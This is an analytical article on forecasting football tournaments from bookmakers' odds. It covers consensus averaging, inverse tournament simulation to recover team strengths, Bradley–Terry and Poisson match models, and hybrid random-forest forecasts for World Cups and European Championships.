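In *Forecasting the Winner of the FIFA World Cup 2010*, Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik (2010) compared several model specifications, some with effects for a team's group and continental confederation. They selected a model with a fixed effect for each team and a random deviation for each bookmaker, which made Spain the favourite with a winning probability of 17.86%. When every bookmaker prices every team, such a model's estimate for each team is its mean log-odds across bookmakers.

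*Bookmaker consensus and agreement for the UEFA Champions League 2008/2009* (Leitner, Zeileis and Hornik, 2011) models both the bookmakers' consensus and their disagreement. The chosen model has two numbers for each club, a mean for the consensus and a standard deviation for how closely the bookmakers agree. The two were strongly correlated, so a simpler model could predict the standard deviation from the consensus without changing the consensus fit.

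Plain means suffice partly because every bookmaker has the same weight within a team. A team's standard deviation affects how far to trust its mean but does not change the mean. The later forecasts therefore use plain team means. *Football meets machine learning* (Zeileis 2026) still averages 24 bookmakers on the log-odds scale to produce one input for the 2026 World Cup forecast.

### What close agreement measures

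For the 2018 World Cup, Zeileis reports that the team means capture 98.7% of the variance in the log-odds of 26 bookmakers and exchanges, with a standard error of 0.184. The standard error is the typical distance between one bookmaker's log-odds and the team's mean, and it corresponds to a difference of about 20% in the odds.

The 98.7% is weak evidence of close agreement, because teams such as Brazil and Panama differ so much in strength that any bookmakers who roughly agree on which teams are good will produce a figure close to 100%. The two published numbers together imply that log-odds had a standard deviation of about 1.6 across the whole data set, almost nine times the typical disagreement about a single team.

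A single standard error also doesn't show which teams bookmakers disagree about most. In 2014, the standard deviation of the raw log-odds across bookmakers was 0.06 for Brazil and 0.62 for Honduras. Part of this difference comes from how bookmakers round their odds. Moving Brazil from 3.75 to 4.00 changes the log-odds by 0.09, while moving Honduras from 1001 to 1501, a common step at such long odds, changes them by 0.41. Bookmakers also have little reason to set precise odds for a team that few customers back.

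If the 26 sources in 2018 had been independent, the standard error of each team's mean would have been 0.184/√26, or 0.036. For Brazil, with a consensus of 16.6%, one standard error on either side would run from 16.1% to 17.1%. This range measures only how much the average might change with a different selection of similar bookmakers. It would be just as narrow if all of them overrated Brazil by the same amount.

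### Twenty-six prices are not 26 opinions

The published odds show clear signs of dependence. In 2014, 16 of the 22 sources quoted exactly 4.00 on Brazil. Round numbers explain some of this agreement, but not why some bookmakers' entire lists match. Betfred and totesport had identical odds on all 32 teams, and so did ApolloBET and Boylesports. In 2016, Betfred and totesport matched again on all 24 teams, as did 32Red and Unibet, while 10Bet and ComeOn differed on only two. Presumably a single trading desk or supplier set the odds for each matching pair, yet the average counts each list twice.

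A standard formula shows what dependence does to an average. If each of n bookmakers has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If bookmakers' errors are independent, the variance of their average error falls towards zero as more bookmakers are included. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance stays above half that of a single bookmaker's error, and averaging 26 bookmakers reduces it only as much as averaging about 1.9 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown because measuring it would require knowing the teams' true chances.

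National bias is one possible source of shared error. Braun and Kvasnicka, in *Against All Odds?*, studied odds from online bookmakers in 12 European countries on qualifying matches for Euro 2008, and found that bookmakers systematically priced their own national teams differently. They argue that customers overrate their own team or are reluctant to bet against it, and that domestic bookmakers can profit from both. Averaging over many countries dilutes such a bias, but the 2016 list relies heavily on firms serving British customers, so any distortion in the odds on England could remain in the average.

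Still, bookmakers do not simply copy one another. In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues found price gaps between competing bookmakers large enough for arbitrage, in which a customer guarantees a profit by backing every result at different firms. They argue that bookmakers' management practices stop informed customers from exploiting these gaps.

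Winning odds differ between bookmakers by similar amounts. Taking the best price on each of the 24 teams at Euro 2016 gives a booksum of 1.005, compared with 1.144 at bwin alone, so shopping around would have removed nearly the whole margin.

Some of these differences contain information. Elaad, Reade and Singleton (2019), in *Information, prices and efficiency in an online betting market*, examined 51 online bookmakers' odds on more than 16,000 English matches. The odds were generally unbiased, but according to the University of Reading's summary, bookmakers did not fully use the information in their competitors' odds. Combining several bookmakers' odds may therefore add information that a single bookmaker's odds leave out.

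### Is the average better than the best bookmaker?

Whichever team wins, the log loss of the rescaled consensus is mathematically guaranteed to be no higher than the mean of the individual bookmakers' log losses. The gain depends on how much the bookmakers disagree. For Euro 2016 it is only about 0.004, roughly the same as raising Portugal's probability from 4.13% to 4.14%.

The guarantee does not cover how the consensus compares with the sharpest bookmaker. Portugal won in 2016, so Paddy Power's 5.8% probability for Portugal gave it a log loss of 2.85, against 3.18 for the consensus. That gap is about 80 times the guaranteed gain, but it shows only that Paddy Power had the shortest odds on the team that happened to win. Choosing the best bookmaker in advance requires a long record, which only match odds can practically provide, and a firm that is good at pricing matches may not be equally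 good at pricing tournaments.

Exchanges are a stronger candidate, since customers with good information can trade there without a bookmaker restricting them. But an exchange needs enough money in the market to produce a good price. In 2014, the exchange Betdaq listed Australia, Algeria, Iran, Costa Rica and Honduras all at 1000, which looks like a price limit and makes the market useless for ranking those five teams. A weighted average could rely on exchanges for favourites and on bookmakers for outsiders. The consensus papers give every source the same weight, which avoids estimating weights from a handful of tournaments.

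### Pushing the forecast away from the middle

An average of good forecasts can be too cautious. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, study separate evidence, and both arrive at 70%. Each has evidence the other lacks, so the combined probability should be higher than the 70% average. If the evidence is independent given the outcome, the correct combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, a probability of 84%.

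Extremizing is a partial version of this adjustment that multiplies the average log-odds by a number γ greater than 1. Setting γ = 1 would give the ordinary average, and with two forecasters, γ = 2 is the same as multiplying their odds. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

The argument for extremizing weakens as forecasters share more information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that forecasts based on the same information need no extremizing. In one of its examples, the best combined forecast is 2/3 when the forecasters share much of their information and 4/5 when they share little. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also finds that more shared information calls for less extremizing, and that it widens the range of cases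 where the average should be made less extreme.

Bookmakers share most of their information, and each price already reflects the bets of many customers, so γ should be close to 1. A tournament complicates the adjustment because the natural starting point for each of 24 teams is 1/24 rather than 1/2. With γ = 1.2, every team's probability at Euro 2016 falls, and the total drops to 0.671. After rescaling, France's probability is 25.9%, up from 21.5% before the adjustment, and Albania's is 0.09%, down from 0.21%.

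This shifts probability from outsiders to favourites, much as the power method does when it removes the margin. A forecaster who wants to correct for favourite–longshot bias has reason to change the margin correction instead, since making the shift at both steps would risk correcting for the same bias twice.

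## Working back from winning probabilities to team strengths

Predicting single matches requires an estimate of each team's strength. The consensus probabilities do not show strength directly because they also reflect the tournament draw. The last step of the method, the inverse tournament simulation, searches for team strengths that reproduce those probabilities in simulated tournaments.

### Equal teams with unequal chances

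In a hypothetical knockout tournament with four teams, A has strength 4, B and C each have strength 2, and D has strength 1. A plays B in one semifinal and C plays D in the other. A team's probability of winning a match is its strength divided by the sum of the two teams' strengths, so A beats B with probability 4/6, or 2/3, and C beats D with the same probability.

To win the title, B has to beat A and then either C or D, and C has to beat D and then either A or B:

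B: 1/3 × (2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3) = 5/27 = 18.5%

C: 2/3 × (2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 7/27 = 25.9%

The same calculation gives A 47.4% and D 8.1%. B and C would each win half of the matches between them, but C is 1.4 times as likely to win the title because its semifinal is easier. Ranking the teams by title odds would therefore wrongly place C above B.

Winning probabilities also exaggerate the gaps between teams. A is four times as strong as D but has almost six times its chance of the title. The effect grows with the number of rounds, because an advantage in each match compounds. A team with a 70% chance of winning each match wins four in a row 24% of the time, whereas a team with a 50% chance does so 6% of the time.

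### The search for strengths

Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024 via Combined Statistical Learning Approaches*, describe the search in the most detail:

1. Choose trial strengths on a logarithmic scale, for example each team's consensus log-odds.
2. Use them to work out the probability of each result in every possible match.
3. Play out the tournament 100,000 times on a computer, deciding each match at random with those probabilities, and count how often each team wins the title.
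4. Convert each team's share of the titles to log-odds, and compare it with the consensus.
5. Stop if the error is below 0.05. Otherwise, raise the strength of every team that won too rarely, lower the strength of every team that won too often, and return to step 2.

The error is the root mean square of the differences across the N teams:

error = √[Σ (simulated log-odds − consensus log-odds)² / N]

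A difference of 0.05 on the log-odds scale changes an outsider's chance by about 5% of its value. For France's 21.5% chance in 2016, it is a change of about 0.8 percentage points. If the error were measured in plain probabilities instead, the search could triple Albania's 0.2% chance with very little increase in the error.

The four-team tournament shows what happens in the first round of the search. It is small enough to calculate the title chances exactly, without simulation.

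| Team | Target title chance | Starting strength (log-odds) | Title chance from starting strengths | Next adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47.4% | −0.10 | 60.6% | Down |
| B | 18.5% | −1.48 | 9.3% | Up |
| C | 25.9% | −1.05 | 27.6% | Down |
| D | 8.1% | −2.42 | 2.6% | Up |

The starting strengths are too far apart because log-odds of winning a tournament exaggerate the gaps between teams. The starting strengths also put C above B. The error is 0.77. With steps of about 0.01, the search needs several dozen rounds to bring the strengths close to the true ratio of 4 : 2 : 2 : 1.

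The formula for the adjustment in the 2024 paper appears to contain a misprint. It divides the direction of the error, which is +1 or −1, by 0.01/n^0.1, where n is the number of the round. Each strength would then change by 100 in the first round and by more in every later one. Since adding 100 to a team's strength multiplies its expected goals by e^100, the search could never settle. Multiplying instead of dividing gives a sensible rule:

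new strength = old strength ± 0.01/n^0.1

The step is added if the team won too rarely and subtracted if it won too often. Its size is 0.01 in the first round and shrinks to 0.0063 by the hundredth. This correction is based on the arithmetic, because neither the Euro 2016 paper by Zeileis and colleagues nor *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) gives a step size, and both refer to the 2010 article for the procedure. It is consistent with Zeileis's slides on the 2018 World Cup, which describe the method as a "simple iterative local search starting from log-odds".

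A successful search is not evidence that the model of a match is right. With 24 teams, there are 23 independent winning probabilities, because they have to add up to 1, and 23 independent differences in strength. The search therefore has as many numbers to adjust as it has targets to hit, and a wrong model could match the odds just as closely. (The consensus probabilities for 2016 add up to 0.996, so an exact match is impossible, but the resulting error is less than a tenth of the tolerance.)

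### Two models of a match

The early versions use the rule from the four-team example, which is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons since 1952:

P(i beats j) = ability of i / (ability of i + ability of j)

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) shows that this is the same as making the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the logarithms of the two abilities. These logarithms are the log-abilities in the consensus papers. For Euro 2016, France's log-ability was −1.748 and Portugal's was −2.538, a difference of 0.790, so France's chance of beating Portugal was 1/(1 + e^(−0.790)), or 68.8%.

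This model has no draws. That suits knockout matches, which always produce a winner, but real group matches often end in draws. Several teams in a simulated group can also finish with the same number of wins. The Euro 2020 paper separates them with extra "fictitious" matches, which no real tournament uses.

For Euro 2024, Groll and colleagues switched to a model of goals. Each team's score follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of fairly rare events, and the expected number of goals depends on the difference in strength:

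log(expected goals of i against j) = 0.15 + strength of i − strength of j

Two equal teams each score e^0.15, or 1.16, goals on average, so each wins 35.9% of the time and 28.2% of matches are drawn. A simulation that produces scores can also rank the teams in each group by points and goal difference. Groll, Ley and colleagues (2019) did this with a larger model in *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the FIFA Women's World Cup 2019*. If a knockout match was level after 90 minutes, they simulated extra time with 0.33 times the expected goals. If it was still level, they tossed a virtual coin for the penalty shootout.

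The two models measure strength on different scales. In the 2024 paper's strengths for Euro 2020, France is 0.536 above Hungary. In the Poisson model, this difference means 1.99 expected goals for France and 0.68 for Hungary, and France wins 68% of the time, draws 20% and loses 12%. Counting half the draws as French wins raises France's winning probability to 78%. The Bradley–Terry model would need a difference of 1.28 in log-ability to give the same 78%, so one unit of Poisson strength corresponds to about 2.4 units of log-ability.

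Actual goals point to a similar ratio. *The Poisson distribution*, a tutorial on modelling counts, relates the goals at the 2018 World Cup to the log-abilities that Zeileis and colleagues derived before the tournament. Each extra unit of log-ability difference added 0.413 (standard error 0.106) to the logarithm of expected goals, and 1/0.413 is also about 2.4.

For the 2018 final, that regression predicts 1.60 goals for France and 0.95 for Croatia. It gives France a 52.5% chance of winning in normal time and puts the chance of a draw at 25.0%. If each side is assumed to win half of the draws, France has about a 65% chance of the trophy, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. The two models agree partly because the tutorial fitted its regression to goals from the same tournament. Still, the agreement suggests that the choice between them has little effect on forecasts of who wins a match.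 It has more effect on forecasts of group tables, where a draw gives each side a point.

### What the numbers mean

Match probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on the differences between teams' log-abilities. Adding the same number to every log-ability, which is equivalent to multiplying every ability by a constant, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The slides for 2018 list France at −1.917 and Croatia at −2.546, while the tutorial lists them at 0.887 and 0.258 because it uses values centred near zero. The gap is 0.629 in both. A negative log-ability therefore does not mean that a team is weak, and comparing France's −1.748 in 2016 with its −1.917 in 2018 does not reveal which team was better.

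The baseline of 0.15 in the Poisson model is also a convention. Groll and colleagues chose it because it is close to results from recent championships, and they report that the exact value has little influence on the strengths. A rough calculation supports this. Using 0.213, the baseline from the 2018 goals, would move all the strengths about 3% closer together and hardly change their order.

The Poisson model could include a term for playing at home, but Groll and colleagues set it to zero in the search, and the Bradley–Terry version never had one. Bookmakers, however, allow for home advantage when they set a host's odds. The search can match the host's high winning probability only by making the team stronger, so the host's estimated strength includes its home advantage.

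This matters little for forecasting the tournament itself, as long as the host plays all its matches at home, but the estimated strength overstates how good the team would be elsewhere. If playing at home raised France's odds of winning a match in 2016 by a quarter, home advantage would account for 0.22 of France's log-ability. France's chance of beating Germany would then fall from 50.5% to 44.9% at a neutral ground, and Germany would be the strongest team in the field.

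The 2019 Women's World Cup in France fits this pattern. Of the 24 teams, the hosts ranked first on odds-based strength, but only third on a rating from past results that corrects for home advantage, and fourth in the FIFA ranking. Bookmakers could have had other reasons to favour France, so home advantage may not explain the whole gap. At the 2014 World Cup in Brazil, the odds implied a much stronger Argentina than its Elo rating did. Zeileis and colleagues similarly attribute this difference to the advantage of Argentina playing on its own continent.

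### How the draw changes the order

In 2018, Spain had a higher winning probability than France (12.5% against 12.1%), but France had the higher log-ability (−1.917 against −1.925). The difference in log-ability gives France only a 50.2% chance of winning a match between them, so it is safer to call them equally strong. The draw gave Spain a slightly better chance of the title. France was a little more likely to survive its group (87.0% against 85.9%), so its disadvantage must have come mainly from the opponents it could expect in the knockout rounds.

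The 2014 World Cup has another near tie. Germany had a 13.4% chance of the title and Spain 11.8%, but Spain's log-ability was 0.007 higher. Spain had to get past the Netherlands and Chile in its group. The paper is inconsistent about which team was stronger. Its text puts the chance of beating Brazil at 41.3% for Germany and 41.2% for Spain, while the log-abilities in its table imply 41.1% and 41.3%. Differences this small are not a sound basis for ranking teams.

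Switzerland and Turkey are a clearer example from among the less-favoured teams at Euro 2016. Switzerland had a 1.4% chance of winning the title and Turkey 1.1%, yet Turkey's log-ability was 0.07 higher, which would make it a slight favourite in a match between the two. Switzerland was in a group with France, Romania and Albania, while Turkey was in one with Spain, Croatia and the Czech Republic.

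Zeileis and colleagues measure the difficulty of a group by averaging the log-abilities of the three teams other than the favourite. In 2016 the average was −3.23 for France's opponents and −2.83 for Spain's. The difference of 0.40 means that a typical opponent of Spain was about one and a half times as strong as a typical opponent of France. According to Leitner and colleagues, weak groups also helped both finalists at Euro 2008, Germany and Spain.

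### Matches and rounds at Euro 2016

The team strengths give a winning probability for every possible match. At Euro 2016, Spain had a 43.7% chance of beating France and a 44.2% chance of beating Germany. England's chances against the same two teams were 38.7% and 39.1%. The most uneven match in the tournament was France against Albania, the weakest team, and France had about an 85% chance of winning it.

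The simulation also counts how often each team reaches each round. These are the survival probabilities for some of the teams, in percent:

| Stage | France | Germany | Spain | England | Italy | Portugal | Switzerland | Turkey | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round of 16 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 91.2 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 66.9 | 55.6 | 39.4 |
| Quarterfinal | 71.7 | 71.8 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 45.6 | 44.2 | 29.7 | 22.8 | 12.8 |
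| Semifinal | 51.7 | 48.3 | 38.8 | 32.9 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Final | 32.5 | 31.0 | 24.3 | 18.0 | 12.0 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Title | 21.2 | 20.0 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Dividing each figure by the one above it shows where a team's route is hardest. France and Germany were equally likely to reach the quarterfinals, but France won 72% of its simulated quarterfinals and Germany 67%. The teams were almost equally strong, so Germany faced tougher opponents at that stage. Switzerland's advantage over Turkey came mostly from the group stage. Once in the semifinals, Turkey was at least as likely as Switzerland to go on and win.

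Albania, the weakest team, still had a 39.4% chance of reaching the round of 16 because 16 of the 24 teams went through. If it got there, its chance of winning its next match was about one in three.

The simulation can also give the probability of particular pairings, which winning odds alone cannot. The most likely finals in 2016 were France against Spain (5.7%) and Germany against Spain (5.4%).

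Forecasters can reuse the same team strengths to update their forecasts during a tournament. Before the 2018 World Cup, Croatia had a 6% chance of reaching the final. *Evaluation of the 2018 FIFA World Cup forecast* (2018) recalculated this chance after the round of 16 and got 27%. Croatia's strength was the same in both calculations. Its chance rose because it had won its matches and Spain, a strong rival, had been knocked out.

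All these figures depend on the match model as well as on the odds. The search matches only the last row of the table to the bookmakers' odds, so a different match model could give the same title chances but different chances of surviving the group. Comparing the models with bookmakers' odds on individual matches would be one way to check which is closer to the bookmakers' opinion.

### Simulation noise and the weakest teams

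Outsiders win so few simulated titles that luck affects the count. In 2014, Honduras had consensus log-odds of −7.630, which corresponds to about 49 titles in 100,000 tournaments. The standard deviation of this count is about 7, or 14%, which is 0.14 on the log-odds scale. That is almost three times the tolerance in the 2024 paper, so the search could raise or lower Honduras's strength just because of the random numbers in that round. Early in the search, an outsider may win no titles at all, which makes its log-odds minus infinity, so the program needs a rule for that case.

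The effect on predicted matches is small. Romania and Albania, who were in the same group in 2016, differed by 0.94 in log-odds but only 0.23 in log-ability. For teams this weak, an error in log-odds therefore shrinks to about a quarter of its size when converted to strength. The noise for Honduras would change its log-ability by about 0.035 and its chance in any match by less than one percentage point. But it could easily change the order of the weakest teams, because Algeria, Iran, Costa Rica and Honduras all had log-abilities between −4.18 and −4.28.

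Running ten times as many simulations reduces the noise by a factor of only about three. Zeileis used a million simulations for the 2018 World Cup.

Noise only partly explains why the simulated chances differ from the consensus. Italy's consensus probability in 2016 was 5.1%, but it won 5.6% of the simulated tournaments. Chance alone would rarely shift the figure for a team with that many simulated titles by more than 0.15 percentage points, so the search must have stopped with Italy's strength slightly too high. The stopping rule in the 2024 paper also allows such errors, because it averages the differences over all teams. With 24 teams, one could be off by as much as 0.24 in log-odds if the others matched perfectly.

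A forecaster can avoid the noise by computing the winning probabilities exactly, as in the four-team calculation above. *Stop Simulating! Efficient Computation of Tournament Winning Probabilities* (Brandes, Marmulla and Smokovic, 2023) shows that this can be much faster than approximating the probabilities by simulation, including for the 32-team World Cups of 2022 and 2023. The method works with any model that gives probabilities of a win, draw and loss, but it ignores scores and treats group tie-breaks, extra time and penalty shootouts as fair coin tosses. In an inverse search, the same trial strengths would always give the same winning probabilities, so every adjustment would respond to a real error.

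### Larger sources of error

The choice of margin correction can affect the estimated strengths more than simulation noise does. With bwin's odds for Euro 2016, switching from the consensus correction to Shin's model lowers Albania's log-odds by 1.3. This would reduce its log-ability by roughly 0.3 and raise France's chance of beating it from 85% to about 89%. The inverse simulation passes any bias in the outsiders' odds on to their estimated strengths, where it is harder to see.

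The model also assumes that a team's strength stays the same throughout the tournament and that every match is independent of the previous ones. *A simulation comparison of tournament designs for the World Men's Handball Championships* (2018) makes the same assumption. It accepts that real probabilities change and can alter a single tournament, but argues that constant ones are good approximations of long-run averages. This defence is reasonable for the paper's purpose of comparing tournament formats, but weaker for working back to team strengths from the odds on a single tournament.

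For example, suppose an outsider is equally likely to be in good or bad form throughout the tournament. Its chance of winning each knockout match is 40% in good form and 20% in bad form, so the average is 30%. Its chance of winning four in a row is the average of 0.4⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is 1.36%. A model with constant strength would need a 34% chance per match to reach that figure, which is higher than the team's actual 30% chance in its first match.

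The same uncertainty affects a favourite less. If its chance is either 60% or 80%, the constant-strength model gives 72% instead of 70%. Only differences in strength count, so uncertainty about form would make the inferred strengths too close together. The model would then underrate favourites against outsiders in single matches. How much this matters depends on how uncertain bookmakers are about each team, which cannot be inferred from their winning odds.

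### Other ways to get strengths from odds

Peter Cotton's method, published in 2021, estimates abilities from winning probabilities in contests with many entrants, such as horse races. It assumes that each entrant's performance is the sum of its ability and a random part, that the random part has the same distribution for everyone, and that the best performance wins. The algorithm searches for the abilities that give each entrant its known chance of winning. It can handle very large fields because it calculates the distribution of the best performance once for the whole field, then removes one entrant at a time.

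Cotton's model suits a race, where everyone competes at once, but it doesn't account for the draw in a football tournament. Applied to the four-team tournament, it would rate C above B because it would treat C's easier semifinal as extra ability. For one common choice of the random part, each entrant's winning probability is proportional to its strength, so C would appear to be 1.4 times as strong as B. The method could still quickly provide starting values for the inverse simulation.

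Wunderlich and Memmert use match odds, which don't depend on the tournament draw. They keep the Elo formula but replace the actual result with the one the odds imply, counting a drawn match as half a win. If the odds give a team a 50% chance of winning and a 26% chance of drawing, the implied result is 0.63. If the ratings predicted 0.58, the team's rating goes up, even if it loses the match. In their data on European clubs, ratings built this way forecast better than ratings built from results or goals.

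Match odds have smaller margins than winning odds and compare two teams directly, so deriving ratings from them doesn't require simulating a tournament or choosing a stopping rule. But these ratings need a long chain of matches to link all the teams. Clubs play every week, whereas national teams play only a few times a year, mostly against others from their own continent. Before a World Cup, there may be few recent matches linking, say, the South American teams with the Asian ones. Winning odds cover all the teams in a single market, so they can be used to compare teams that have not met for years.

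## Forecasting models that take the odds as an input

For the 2018 World Cup, Zeileis used only the odds and made Brazil the favourite. *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* (Groll, Ley and colleagues, 2018) used the odds as one of 16 variables, alongside others such as the FIFA ranking, GDP per capita and the average age of the squad. It then added a measure of strength from past results and made Spain the favourite.

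The two approaches merged for the 2019 Women's World Cup, when Zeileis joined Groll and colleagues and log-ability became an input. They used the same design to forecast Euro 2020, Euro 2024 and the 2026 World Cup. The group calls this a hybrid model because some of its inputs are estimates from other statistical models.

Log-ability avoids two problems with the variable it replaced. The 2018 model used each team's probability of winning the title, taken from the odds of one firm, the German state betting agency ODDSET. That probability depends on the draw, and it barely separates weak teams from each other. In 2002, ODDSET's odds gave France a 14.9% chance, Denmark 1.2%, Uruguay 0.9% and Senegal 0.6%. By these odds, Denmark was twice as likely to win as Senegal, but their values in the model differed by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 14 points between France and Uruguay.

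### The inputs for one match

Groll, Hvattum and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024 via Combined Statistical Learning*, started with 21 variables and kept the eight most useful. Three of the eight are strength estimates:

- **Past results:** a rating fitted to all international matches of the previous eight years. A match loses half its weight every three years, and a World Cup match counts four times as much as a friendly.
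- **Log-ability:** the strength inferred from the winning odds.
- **Player rating:** the squad's average "plus-minus" score. The method cuts club and international matches into segments at each substitution or red card, then estimates how much each player's presence changes the goal difference.

The other five variables are the squad's average market value on the website Transfermarkt, the FIFA ranking, GDP per capita, the recent results of the country's clubs in European competitions, and the number of players at clubs that reached the Champions League semifinals.

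The model uses the difference between the two teams on each variable. France played Germany at Euro 2020, and four of the differences were:

| Input | France | Germany | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past results | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Log-ability | 0.334 | 0.249 | 0.085 |
| Player rating | 0.129 | 0.170 | −0.041 |
| FIFA rank | 2 | 12 | −10 |

The odds and past results favoured France slightly, while the player ratings favoured Germany. The model has to learn from earlier tournaments how much weight to give each input.

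None of the eight variables records which team is the host. A host's log-ability includes its home advantage, so Germany's advantage must have entered the 2024 forecast mainly through the odds.

### From differences to goals

Each match provides two rows of data. For a match between France and Germany, one row has France's goals and the differences between the teams from France's side, and the other has Germany's goals and the same differences with the signs reversed. The five European Championships from 2004 to 2020 had 195 matches, so the training data has only 390 rows.

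Most of the learning happens in a random forest, which averages the predictions of thousands of decision trees. *A hybrid random forest approach for modeling and prediction of international football* (Groll, 2023) shows a simple tree for the World Cups of 2002 to 2014. The tree first separates out teams ranked at least 15 places above their opponent. It then divides the remaining teams by whether their title chance, as implied by the odds, is more than 0.3 percentage points below their opponent's. The prediction for a team is the average number of goals in its group, of which there are three. In this tree, the odds affect the prediction for every team, including clear underdogs, except those ranked at least 15 places above their opponent.

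Each tree in a random forest uses a random sample of the rows and chooses each split from a random selection of variables. For Euro 2024, the best setting was one variable per split, so log-ability was available at only about one split in eight, however informative it was. This limits how closely the forest's predictions can follow the odds.

The final forecast for Euro 2024 gave the forest a weight of 85% and a regression 15%. (A third method, gradient boosting, got no weight because it did worse, perhaps for lack of data.) Nobody can work through thousands of trees by hand, but the regression is simple. In terms of the differences between the teams, it is:

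log(expected goals) = 0.131 + 0.404 × log-ability + 0.094 × market value + 0.088 × GDP + 0.016 × Champions League players − 0.0017 × FIFA rank

The regression uses the logarithms of market value and GDP. If France and Germany had the same market value, GDP and number of Champions League players, it would give France e^0.182, or 1.20, expected goals and Germany 1.08. The inverse simulation, which uses only log-ability, with a coefficient of 1, would give 1.26 and 1.07. The regression's coefficient on log-ability is smaller partly because market value and the other variables account for some of the same differences in strength.

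The remaining steps are the same whichever method supplies the expected goals. If the two scores are treated as independent Poisson counts, expected goals of 1.20 for France and 1.08 for Germany give France a 38.7% chance of winning and Germany 32.9%, with a 28.4% chance of a draw. In a knockout match, with extra time and a penalty shootout treated as a coin toss, France would go through 53% of the time. The real match was in the group stage, and France won 1–0. To simulate the tournament, the computer draws a score for every match from its Poisson distributions, applies the official rules for the group tables, and repeats the whole tournament 100,000 times.

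### How important the odds are

Groll and colleagues measure a variable's importance by shuffling its values at random among the matches and checking how much worse the predictions get. In the Euro 2024 study, log-ability and market value were the most important of the 21 variables, followed by past results and player ratings. Log-ability is also important in the regression. France's log-ability was 0.536 higher than Hungary's at Euro 2020, which on its own raises France's expected goals by 24%.

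The predictors' order of importance changes from one dataset to another. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020*, market value came first and log-ability second. For the 2019 Women's World Cup, past results were by far the most important, and log-ability was only slightly ahead of the FIFA ranking. One likely reason is the quality of the odds. The training data covered the women's tournaments of 2011, for which Groll and colleagues found odds from only one bookmaker, and 2015, for which they found three. Those three bookmakers' odds on Thailand ranged from 401 to 5001.

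A variable's importance also depends on which other variables are in the model. If a forecaster added an exact copy of log-ability, the forest would use the two copies about equally often and each would seem less important, although the information in the odds would be the same. Removing one copy would not make the forecasts worse. The Euro 2024 models show a milder overlap. The forest ranked past results and player ratings third and fourth, but the regression gave them a weight of zero, presumably because log-ability and market value already contained most of their useful information.

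A high importance score therefore shows that the model relies on the odds, but not how much accuracy it would lose without them. Nor is it evidence that the odds affect results, since changing a team's odds would not make the team score more goals.

### Tests against match odds

Groll and colleagues test the models by leaving out one tournament, fitting each model to the others, and predicting the matches of the one left out. They repeat this for each tournament and compare the predictions with bookmakers' odds on the same matches. The table shows the average probability given to the actual result, the share of matches in which the most probable result occurred, and the ranked probability score (RPS), an error measure for which lower is better.

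| Tournaments | Forecast | Probability of actual result | Correct picks | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cups 2002–2014 (250 matches) | Past results only | 41.5% | 53.2% | 0.190 |
| | Forest with 16 variables, including odds | 41.0% | 54.8% | 0.192 |
| | Same forest plus past results | 41.9% | 55.6% | 0.187 |
| | Match odds | 42.5% | 52.4% | 0.188 |
| Euros 2004–2016 (144 matches) | Hybrid forest | 38.2% | 48.6% | 0.213 |
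| | Match odds | 40.0% | 49.3% | 0.203 |
| Euros 2004–2020 (195 matches) | Forest and regression combined | 39.9% | 49.2% | 0.2015 |
| | Match odds | 40.5% | 51.8% | 0.1973 |

On the World Cups, the hybrid forest performed about as well as the bookmakers, doing better on two measures and worse on one. On the European Championships, the bookmakers did better on all three. Groll and colleagues similarly report that the forests in *Predicting matches in international football tournaments with random forests* (Schauberger and Groll, 2018) came close to the bookmakers or beat them on the same World Cups.

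The hybrid's most favourable result comes from the 2018 World Cup. In *A hybrid random forest to predict soccer matches in international tournaments*, Groll, Ley and colleagues (2019) found that their model clearly outperformed the betting odds over the 64 matches. They had published the forecast before the tournament, which makes this a better kind of test than the others, but it covers only one tournament.

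These differences are small given the number of matches. At the Euros from 2004 to 2020, the bookmakers picked 101 results correctly and the combined model picked 96. If exactly one of them was right in 15 of the matches, the bookmakers would have been right in 10 of those and the model in 5. Two equally good forecasters would split 15 such matches at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to both the bookmakers and the hybrid. Bookmakers set match odds a few days before each match, so by the quarterfinals they have seen every team play several times, while the hybrid's inputs date from before the tournament. But Groll and colleagues removed the bookmakers' margin by proportional scaling, the least accurate method in Goto and colleagues' tests. They also tested the hybrid on the same Euros they had used to choose its eight variables and 85:15 weighting,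 which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The weighting hardly matters, because the forest alone had an RPS of 0.2016.

None of these comparisons shows what the odds add, because none includes the same model without the odds. The World Cup comparisons come closest. Adding past results to a forest that already had the odds lowered the RPS from 0.192 to 0.187. Adding the odds and the 15 other variables to past results lowered it from 0.190 to 0.187. The odds may account for most of that second improvement or hardly any of it. Refitting the forest without the odds would be an easy way to measure their contribution.

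### Why a hybrid is not an independent rival

A hybrid model can match the odds without adding any information to them. A model that passed the log-abilities unchanged to the simulated tournament would reproduce the consensus probabilities, even if all its other inputs were worthless. For Euro 2024, the hybrid's winning probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the consensus across the 24 teams. They agree partly because the hybrid uses the odds as an input, though sensible forecasts tend to agree anyway. If the bookmakers overrated England, the hybrid would probably overrate England too.

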